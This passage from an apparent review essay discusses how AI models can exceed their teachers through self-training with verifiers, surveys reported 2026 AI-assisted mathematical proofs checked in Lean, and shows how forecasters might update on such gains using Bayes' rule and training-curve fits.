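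In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that a student can reach an error of the order of the teacher's error squared. The result assumes that a simplified random model describes the network accurately, which their simulations support. The student learns the broad pattern in the teacher's answers before it learns the teacher's peculiar mistakes, so the gain depends on stopping training in between. Without early stopping, the student ends with exactly the teacher's error. If the correct answers mix simple and complicated patterns, the best stopping time can differ between them, and the gain may then be less than quadratic.

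Medvedev and colleagues' limit assumes a student that starts with no knowledge, so it doesn't apply to pre-trained students, such as GPT-4 in the OpenAI experiment, which can use what they learned in pre-training. But pre-training happens only once, so it can't explain gains that continue over many generations of students that learn only from each other.

### Checking answers as a source of gain

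In self-training, a model also learns from its own output: it produces many answers and trains on those that pass a filter. Without the filter, a perfect imitator would only learn to do what it already does, so the gain has to come from the difference between how well the model produces answers and how well the filter checks them.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right. A checker that accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones keeps 32 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The filtered set is therefore 73% correct, and training on it raises the model's accuracy above 40%. A checker that accepted answers at random would leave the set at 40% correct, and the model would not improve.

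The same calculation shows why later rounds may improve the model less. The checker missed the 12 wrong answers, so the model trained on them. If the checker is no better in the next round, it will probably accept the same mistakes again. The process stops helping when most of the remaining mistakes are ones the checker accepts.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three ways that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Some problems take more computation to solve than to check, such as a puzzle whose solution anyone can verify quickly. In matters of taste, people recognise good writing that they couldn't have written, but nobody can measure exactly how good it is. In matters of fact, recognising the right name may be easier than recalling it.

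The gap between verifying a fact and producing it is often temporary. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed once the models had seen the fact often enough. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model that used such checks to filter its own training data could let outdated answers back in.

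For gains to continue, models have to get better at checking solutions as well as producing them, and that doesn't happen automatically. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The models' accuracy in judging another model's solutions changed by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points. Training the same models only to judge their own solutions raised that accuracy by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. It also made them about as good at solving problems as ordinary RL did, and the largest model needed only about a quarter as many tokens. Learning to check solutions can therefore help models produce better ones, although the correct verdicts in this training came from known answers, not from the models.

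### Two rounds with an exact verifier

If gains faded only because of faulty checking, they should not fade with an exact verifier. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested a language model with 4 billion parameters on a task where checking takes almost no effort and is always right. The model sees two examples of a text transformation, such as turning a full name into initials, and has to write a short program that also works on examples it hasn't seen. A computer checks the program by running it and comparing its output with the right answer.

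New tasks are easy to make. Strozzi's code generates a random program, runs it on invented names, dates and email addresses, and keeps the inputs and outputs. Inferring a program from these examples is much harder. A random program from the same language fits the visible examples only 0.5% of the time.

The base model in this study had already trained on pairs of examples and programs that the code generated. Each round of self-training then had three steps:

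1. The current model writes programs for new tasks.
2. The verifier runs them, and only those that also handle the hidden examples survive.
3. The next version of the model trains on the surviving programs. It never trains on the original program behind a task.

No stronger model took part, so any new ability would have had to come from the loop. Strozzi calls the outcome compounding if the gains grow from round to round, or if the trained model solves more than its base model can with many attempts. Otherwise, the outcome is amplification. Compounding corresponds roughly to expansion and amplification to sharpening, but Strozzi's labels also depend on whether one round helps the next.

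Strozzi used two sets of 200 test tasks, an easy set and a hard set whose programs could have one more part than those in training, and ran the whole process four times. With eight attempts per task, the share of easy tasks solved rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the hard tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. In one of the four runs, the second round slightly lowered the share of easy tasks solved.

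In the first run, the gain on the hard tasks had instead risen from 3.2 points in the first round to 3.9 in the second, averaged over six ways of dividing the examples. The rise disappeared when Strozzi repeated the training, so the first run alone could have misleadingly suggested that gains were starting to compound.

The number of attempts then decided which model was ahead.

| Test tasks | Base model, 8 attempts | After two rounds, 8 attempts | Base model, 64 attempts | After two rounds, 64 attempts |
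|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

These percentages come from one run, but in all four runs and on both sets, the base model solved 6 to 15 more tasks out of 200 than the trained model when each had 64 attempts. Self-training had made the model's attempts more alike, and on the easy tasks, going from 8 to 64 attempts added 22 percentage points for the base model but 8.5 for the trained one.

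Strozzi attributes the shrinking gains to the model running out of tasks that its base could solve. The results only partly support this. On the easy tasks, the base model could solve 22 points more with 64 attempts than with 8, and two rounds had raised the success rate with 8 attempts by only 7 of those points. Gains slowed in the second round even though about two thirds of that gap remained, so the narrowing of the model's attempts may also have slowed progress.

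The trained model solved fewer tasks when given many attempts, even though its self-generated training data became more varied. The average number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1 between rounds. An evaluator who measured only this variety would have missed the decline.

Strozzi also trained a critic, a second version of the same model that picks the most promising program when several fit the visible examples. When these programs disagreed on the hidden examples, the critic picked a correct one about 92% of the time, compared with 53% for a simple choice. This added 9.1 points across all tasks. The gap between producing and checking programs was therefore useful, but it also shrank as self-training continued, because the candidate programs disagreed less often.

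The study is small, with one model, one artificial programming language, four training runs and only two rounds. Its first test for compounding is also strict, because a model that improved steadily by three points in every round would fail it for not accelerating. The result at 64 attempts is stronger evidence. It shows that an exact verifier isn't enough to take a model beyond its base, since a verifier can only choose among the attempts the model makes.

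### Better verdicts, harder problems or new attempts

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, removed the outside verifier. Their model solves puzzles in which it must work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. It writes several solutions and judges each one several times. It keeps a solution for training, labelled good or bad, only if enough of its judgements agree. Training then makes the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones.

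With the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, they could replace the model's own verdicts with true ones in any round.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Two rounds with its own verdicts | 43.3% |
| Three rounds with its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| One round with its own verdicts, then one with true verdicts | 53.2% |

With its own verdicts, the model gained 9.7 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. These figures overstate the later gains, because they are the best results from several settings for how strongly the judgements had to agree. With some other settings, another round lowered accuracy. A second round with true verdicts added 12.5 points, nearly five times as much as a second round with the model's own. The model could still have improved a lot by training on these puzzles, but its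 verdicts didn't separate good solutions from bad ones accurately enough for it to do so.

Making the problems harder in stages helped this model much less than making the verdicts more accurate. Using its own verdicts, the model reached 44.8% when it trained on easier puzzles before harder ones, compared with 44.1% after three ordinary rounds.

A model can sometimes supply accurate verdicts itself. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that criticised and revised its solutions over several turns reached 52.8% without true answers and 53.6% with them. The 1-billion-parameter version improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% by judging its own solutions. A model seems to need some competence before its verdicts are reliable enough to help. On more realistic reasoning problems, Qi and colleagues found only modest gains and sometimes losses, so the 12-billion-parameter result may not carry over.

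Revising a solution after criticism, as the 12-billion-parameter model did, can lead a model to answers it rarely finds on a first try. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) built this kind of revision into RL. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model by ordinary RL on hard mathematics problems until it stopped improving. Then they added a verifier that points out where a solution goes wrong.

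The verifier's training relied on the fact that mistakes are easier to find with a correct solution at hand. One copy of the model was given the correct solution and wrote feedback on a faulty attempt. Another copy learned to give similar feedback without the solution. The main model then practised by repeatedly making an attempt, receiving feedback and trying again. Its reward depended on whether the final answer was right.

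This took the model past its plateau, while the same amount of additional ordinary RL brought no improvement. On problems the original model had solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The model received no feedback in these tests, so it could use what it had learned without that help.

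The correct solutions explain only a small part of this. In another test, the model wrote its own feedback, and no copy saw a correct solution. Its first-attempt accuracy over both groups of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from practising revision, though the reward still relied on known answers. Practising revision probably helps because a second or third try sometimes succeeds where a first try almost never does, which gives training some successes to reinforce. The trained verifier made a bigger difference when the model could keep revising during the test. After 20 rounds of feedback, accuracy reached 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% when the model wrote its own feedback.

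A plateau under one method is thus a poor estimate of what a model can learn. Wu and Raghunathan showed that the ceiling can move, but they ran only one iteration of this training, so they did not test whether it keeps moving. They also did not compare the new model's first attempts with a very large number of attempts by the original, so some or all of the gain could be sharpening.

Harder problems are more useful for training when there is a reliable way to check the answers. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), a language model writes small simulated worlds as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running the program gives the right answer to questions such as what would have happened if a drug had been given, even when the model that wrote the program can't work it out by reasoning. Training on increasingly complex worlds improved the results, and a model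 could improve by training on worlds it had written. Astorga and colleagues describe this as one step of bootstrapping, so the result doesn't show whether the improved model could write worlds that would improve it again.

Accurate new information about which attempts succeed is the best-supported cause of gains, but it doesn't make them compound by itself. Strozzi's verifier was perfect, and the gains still shrank. Harder problems alone don't make gains compound either. Strozzi's base model failed on almost a third of the easy tasks even after 64 attempts, so it already had plenty of unsolved problems but lacked successes to learn from. Gains seem to last longer when the model also has a way to produce better attempts than its usual ones, as AlphaGo Zero did through search and Wu and Raghunathan's model did through revision.

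None of these language-model studies has shown that combination working over many rounds. The most direct test would be to repeat Wu and Raghunathan's procedure, using new problems that the improved model seldom solves and a new verifier trained on that model's mistakes. If the second and third rounds added about as much as the first, and the final model still outperformed the original when both were allowed thousands of attempts, that would be good evidence of compounding.

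## Results that no demonstrator had produced

The self-trained models in those studies practised on problems whose answers the researchers already had. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. No demonstrations of these proofs existed, so the systems can't have copied them.

Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language for stating mathematics formally. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. People then only have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one had failed.

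### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ operations, because each of the *n*² entries in the result needs *n* multiplications. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting large matrices into quarters and applying his method repeatedly lowers the exponent from 3 (log₂ 8) to about 2.81 (log₂ 7). The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. It can't be below 2, since the result has *n*² entries to fill in. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37.

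On 6 October, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the method takes a completely different approach from the earlier records. For matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*^2.37 is about 3 billion and *n*^2.25 is 1 billion, though these figures ignore constant factors that may be very large.

On 24 November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the paper formalizes the exponent in Lean and that outside researchers have re-proved the October method.

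The second proof surprised experts more. It establishes a lower bound, which covers every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, whereas anyone can try out a proposed algorithm. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

Aaronson had also often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2. Denoising can't explain a result like this, because a vote among those experts would have picked the wrong answer.

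### The Unique Games Conjecture

Each node in a network needs a colour. Each link has a rule that pairs up the colours at its two ends, so choosing a colour for one end leaves exactly one allowed colour for the other. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each colour on one node and following the links to colour the rest.

Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes hard once some rules have to be broken. He proposed that for any small number ε, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can hold together from those in which at most a fraction ε can. If a problem is NP-hard, a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large class of problems that most researchers believe have none.

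The conjecture matters because it has consequences for problems such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture holds, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

OpenAI's proof, which it also released on 6 October, has a Lean certificate. Aaronson published the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

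A code here is a way of writing a colour as a long string of bits, so that a test can judge from a few bits whether the whole string is properly formed. A noise test compares the bit at one place with the bit at a slightly altered place. Earlier work relied on the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz wrote that the new code is neither, and called its recursive structure "alien craziness".

Her other comments make the proof's novelty harder to assess. The paper was so badly written that she needed AI help to read it, and it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results. She also thought there might still be a proof using a more natural code. She wrote these messages on the evening of the release, so "completely new" is a leading expert's first impression and may change as people study the proof.

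### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A whole number *x* has roughly a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding these chances for all numbers up to a million gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate for numbers up to *n* never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

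On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which concerns primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. Alpöge did not publish the written version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to 科学网's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) ("Lean mathematics community certifies that AI has conquered the Riemann hypothesis").

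A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The communities confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had run it and obtained the same exported proof.
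3. Two independent tools found that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several separately written checkers accept the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. He found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

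The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler analogue of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His method constructs a function that is zero at many points, and to a high order at each. Such functions can't have too many zeros, which limits the number of points. The high order comes from taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge looked for a substitute and steered the work towards a promising setting. Claude then proposed a chain of "theta lifts", a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. The proposed chain had √*X* steps for a sum over numbers up to *X*. Alpöge cited that length as one of many ideas from Claude that had astonished him.

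### Known ideas, recombined

A sceptic could accept all these theorems and still argue that the models combined published techniques more persistently than people do. The best evidence for this view is the proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model produced in October. The full hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and the weaker result is that none is more than 3/8 away from it. Number theorists have worked through the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it needed only previously unnoticed connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

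Henry Yuen gives a similar account of another OpenAI proof in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. The proof shows that if two players who share quantum resources can't always win a game, their chance of winning many copies of it at once shrinks exponentially. Yuen writes that the proof starts where his own paper stopped and continues with tricks that specialists in other fields probably knew collectively. This resembles skill generalisation, though Yuen also describes an unexplained "leap of intuition" in the model's published reasoning.

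Patience seems to explain the October results less well than knowing the techniques of many fields at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the results, reports that the average result took roughly three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. An average over successes leaves out the compute spent on failures, and a model can produce a great deal of text in three hours. Still, specialists had spent careers on some of these problems.

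Persistence fits the Riemann proof better, since Alpöge and Claude worked towards it for weeks. But the proof's length is a poor measure of how much work the theorem required. Within five days of the release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and that version also passed Rubinstein's checks.

Taken loosely enough, the recombination objection can't fail, because every proof recombines axioms. The Riemann proof uses only three beyond Lean's basic rules. To make the objection testable, its supporters have to say how large the recombined pieces are. If they mean published theorems and techniques, then the following would count in their favour:

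- In a rewritten proof, every important definition has a precedent.
- Specialists find each connection between the pieces routine once someone has pointed it out.

A proof that depended on an object with no precedent would count against them, especially if that object later solved other problems. The code in the Unique Games proof is a candidate. If someone finds the more natural proof that Moshkovitz suspects exists, the code will turn out to be unnecessary, though the model will still have invented it. Impossibility results provide a stricter test, because when mathematicians have shown that a family of methods can't prove a theorem, any proof of it must contain something from outside that family.

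It is not yet clear whether the Riemann proof only combines known methods or also introduces new ones. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both known, but using a chain whose length grows with the problem may not have been. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "new ideas in this proof", and 科学网 quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard as saying that the proof's ideas will take time to understand. Rubinstein has begun a 265-page explanation in ordinary mathematical language, which still depends on thirteen unproved intermediate statements. It includes a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses, which is the kind of evidence needed to answer the question.

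Different systems sometimes prove the same theorem. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This means that a quantity called the permanent of a matrix can't be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications, although the similar-looking determinant can. The proofs give different lower bounds on the number of operations, roughly exp(log^(4/3) *n*) in Anthropic's and exp(log^(5/4) *n*) in OpenAI's. The release of two proofs on the same day suggests that more than one system could reach the necessary ideas. It doesn't show whether those ideas were old, since two systems could also have found similar new ones.

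Mathematicians admire many human proofs for connecting familiar ideas in an unexpected way, so even if every one of these proofs is a recombination, that wouldn't place them below human work.

### The ceiling these proofs refute

Systems trained on human data have now produced hundreds of results on open problems, for which nobody had a proof. The best person's score on each of these problems was zero, so a single verified proof is enough to show that imitating human data does not limit a system to what the best person had done on each question.

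The OpenAI results are clearer evidence than the Riemann proof, because an expert chose the setting for that proof and worked on it alongside the model. The proof could therefore be credited to the expert and the model as a team.

Selective publication of successes can't save the claim that demonstrators set a ceiling, but it does limit what else those successes show. Cunningham's super-strong standard compares average errors over a set of questions, so a system could prove the Unique Games Conjecture and still fall short by failing many questions that some mathematician can answer. The Riemann hypothesis helps here because people had named it as a challenge long before AI solved it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that after earlier successes one could still ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems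 happened to suit it.

These results do not show which part of training made them possible. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, that model had resolved more than 100 open problems. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning on ten results, estimates of the compute, and figures on how many problems it attempted, but these describe what the model did after training. Its success might come mainly from pre-training on human mathematics, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, imitation of earlier models' reasoning, or long thinking while it worked on the problems.

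A pass@k comparison of the base model and versions saved at different stages of training would help here, with Lean checking the attempts. Each version would need the same tools and a comparable total compute budget. Outsiders can't run this comparison because the companies haven't released those versions.

### Research without an exact check

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. But results from AI research were much less impressive in October.

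*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which an AI agent has to invent a machine-learning technique and run its own experiments. The researchers compare the improvement the agent achieves with that from a recent human paper the model has never seen. The first comparison used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents didn't have to rediscover SDPO and could use any idea that worked equally well.

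The best method that recent frontier models invented achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. For example, if SDPO raised a score from 50 to 60, that method would raise it to 51.5.

An agent can get feedback by training a model and measuring the result, but each measurement costs money and may vary by chance, and a failed run doesn't show which part of the idea was wrong. Lean can check a step in a proof for much less money, and the result is definite. The comparison also uses only one human innovation, which the researchers presumably chose because it worked well. A typical human research project might not reach 15% of it either.

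In Epoch AI's other study, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) built a collection of tasks that Epoch employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They judged AI output by the standards they apply to people. In the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, again grading the work by hand. None met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The percentages include partial credit, so a model can earn most of the points without meeting the standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

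The models' weaknesses in research tasks are more informative than the averages. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poor verifiers of their own research.

Although OpenAI's October proofs came from an internal system, the contrast also appears within a single model. GPT-6.2 Astra fell well short of an employee's standard on Epoch's tasks, but Aaronson reports in his November post that it supplied the main ideas for a fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way of connecting a network. The algorithm solved a problem that had been open for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who published the algorithm, mainly verified and simplified it.

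Exact checking probably explains part of this difference. A theorem has a precise statement, and a wrong first attempt at a proof eventually reaches a step that doesn't work, whereas a dull research plan contains no step that fails in this way. But the tasks also differ in other ways. Epoch's require background knowledge about the organisation, and someone has to decide what would be interesting. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers could give a model the same theorems with and without Lean, and have it choose its best proof by its own judgement when Lean is unavailable.

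### Training a model only on the past

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test for discovery outside mathematics, which the Free Press Journal described in October 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Like the Brahe example, the test concerns whether old records can support an idea their writers didn't have.

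The ingredients for general relativity were available. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. A successful model would have to connect these facts, find the right equations and use them to calculate Mercury's extra 43 seconds.

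The exact training cutoff makes a big difference. In a 1911 paper, Einstein calculated how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight and got half the value that general relativity gives. A model that repeated this figure might only have learned it from his paper, while one that doubled it for the right reasons would have gone further. With a cutoff of 1904, the task would be far harder.

Researchers have built models with old training cutoffs, though on a much smaller scale than today's leading systems. Ranke-4B, from a group at the universities of Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters. The earliest version has a 1913 cutoff and was trained on about 80 billion tokens. Another model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English texts published before 1931. Neither is known to have anticipated a major scientific discovery. This is weak evidence about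 larger models, because too little text from before 1911 may survive to train a model that is good at physics.

A success could also be misleading if later knowledge had leaked into the model. Libraries sometimes list a reprint under its original date even though it has a modern introduction or footnotes. The developers of talkie found that an early version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Leaks can also enter after the main training, for example when a modern model writes practice conversations or grades the old model's answers. Asking the model about later events can reveal some leaks, but this might miss a single footnote about curved space that could still spoil the test.

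The people running the test also know the answer. If they prompt a model for a geometric theory of gravity, they give away the central idea, much as Liu and colleagues helped their model by shortening its memory in a way that suited Newton's laws. A fairer procedure would fix the prompts and scoring in advance and include many discoveries, along with some plausible theories that turned out to be false. Otherwise, a model that proposed a thousand theories might get credit for the one that people now recognise as correct.

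The 2026 theorems avoid most of the leakage problem, since nobody knew their proofs when training began. The developers of a model with an old cutoff could also control every stage of its training. They could test it after it had only learned to predict old texts, test it again after reinforcement learning on problems from the same period, and publish the results. If it could explain Mercury's orbit only after the reinforcement learning, that would be some of the best evidence yet about where a discovery came from.

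## How a forecaster should reason from the gain

Most forecasts start from a modest gain, such as a model scoring 71% on a test where its best teacher scored 66%. What this implies about the next version depends on how surprising the score would have been if the gain were bounded. It would hardly have been surprising, because voting, skill selection and RL on familiar steps can each lift a system past its teachers and then stop producing gains.

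### What the bare fact is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how small the effect is. All the figures in this example are invented. A forecaster gives open-ended improvement a 30% chance and bounded gain 70%. The forecaster thinks that a system would beat its best teacher with probability 0.95 if its improvement is open-ended, and with probability 0.80 if its gain is bounded. Once the system does beat its best teacher, the chance of open-ended improvement becomes

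$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.80} \approx 0.34$$

The estimate barely moves because 0.95 is only about 1.2 times 0.80. A forecaster who believed that bounded systems rarely beat their teachers, and so used 0.20 instead of 0.80, would have gone from 30% to 67% after seeing the same gain. People who disagree about what a gain means may therefore be disagreeing about how easily imitation produces one, which experiments can settle.

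Suppose that researchers repeat the training with better teachers and more compute, and the system keeps its lead over the best teacher. The forecaster gives this result a probability of 0.70 under open-ended improvement and 0.15 under bounded gain. The estimated probability of open-ended improvement then rises from 34% to about 70%. If the lead disappears instead, it falls to about 15%.

The chess imitators' lead over their teachers shrank to nothing as the teachers improved. This result is discouraging, but it deserves less than full weight because the models stayed the same size and may have been too small to learn from the better players.

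The figure of 0.15 also depends on how much the researchers increased compute. A bounded gain can easily persist through a doubling if the system is still well below its limit, so after a doubling the right figure might be 0.60, and the news would again be weak evidence. After a thousandfold increase, the figure might be 0.05.

The starting probability still matters after both observations. A forecaster who began at 10% ends at 38%, and one who began at 60% ends at 89%.

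### When the observations overlap

The step from 34% to 70% is correct only if 0.70 and 0.15 are the chances of a persistent lead given that the system already had a lead. If the forecaster estimated them without assuming an existing lead, the calculation counts the original lead twice, because a persistent lead already includes it. The forecaster should then go directly from 30% to 67%. The mistake raises the estimate by only three percentage points here.

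A flaw shared by two benchmarks can distort the estimate much more. Suppose the system also keeps its lead on a second benchmark. A forecaster who treats this as independent evidence multiplies the odds by the same ratio again and arrives at 92%. But there may be a 10% chance, under either view, that the answers to both benchmarks leaked into the training data, and that such a leak would produce a persistent lead by itself. Under bounded gain, the leak then accounts for two thirds of the 0.15 probability of a persistent lead. If a system with a bounded gain has shown a persistent lead once, it will probably show one again because of the same leak. The second benchmark therefore raises the estimate only from 70% to 71%.

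A second test is most useful if it shares none of the first test's possible flaws. Ten more benchmarks drawn from the same websites as the first may add less evidence than one set of questions written after the model finished training.

### Extrapolating a training curve

A forecaster can fit a curve to the scores recorded during a training run. On the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues use, a run has made half its total gain at compute $C_{\text{mid}}$, and the steepness *B* determines how quickly it makes the rest. In their longest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, *B* was about 1.7. At that value, the run has made 76% of its gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 91% at four times. Each further doubling of compute cuts the remaining gain to about a third of what it was.

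An S-curve fitted to the first half of this run put the ceiling at 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the same scores. Leaving out the scores before 5,000 hours of processor time lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74 but didn't change the S-curve's.

This is good evidence that an S-curve can locate a plateau, but the formula assumes that a plateau exists. The fitting procedure also searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have found that there was no ceiling. The second half of the run tested the assumption, and the scores did flatten.

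The forecast also covered a narrow target, the score on 1,000 problems held back from the training collection. In runs that used fewer problems per update, that score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks stalled. Allowing longer responses slowed early progress but raised the final level, so someone comparing a short and a long limit early on would have wrongly chosen the short one.

A close fit to a run's early scores is no reason to prefer an S-curve to a straight line in the logarithm of compute, or the reverse. Cheng and colleagues found that both fitted the same early scores and diverged only later, and which one then predicted better varied with both the benchmark and the run. They also proved that, in their simplified model of RL, both should fit closely over a limited stretch of training.

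In the invented example below, a system starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 70%, with *B* = 1. The straight line is tangent to the S-curve at the midpoint.

| Compute, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 65.5% | 73.8% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 102.6% |

Doubling the compute separates the curves by less than half a point, which random variation in most tests would hide, but a tenfold increase separates them by more than 8 points. A forecaster who wants to know which curve is right should therefore fund one long run before several short ones.

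Even the unit of compute can change a fitted ceiling. For the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics and code, the estimated ceiling on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when they measured compute in processor hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. The model had so far improved from about 29% to 37%, which is less than half of its eventual gain under the first estimate and most of it under the second. They warn that such values do not establish long-run ceilings.

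If performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, it has no plateau, so the improvement counts as open-ended, but each equal step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* estimates from results for OpenAI's reasoning models that RL training compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute when the model answers. Developers could afford such increases while RL was a tiny part of their budgets, but the preprint argues that the increases will soon become impractical. A forecast in terms of compute should therefore also state how much compute anyone is likely to buy.

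On some tasks, current systems score close to zero, so a forecaster has no trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For the rest, he would reason from how hard the task is, how much training data exists and how expensive it is to get a reward signal. He reprints a 2016 magazine table of what AI could do, which mentions neither programming nor mathematics, so anyone who extended its trends would have missed both.

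### Pretraining loss as an early predictor

A forecaster may also want an estimate before RL has started. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues looked for such an estimate in their chess models. They compared 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and varying numbers of human games from Lichess.

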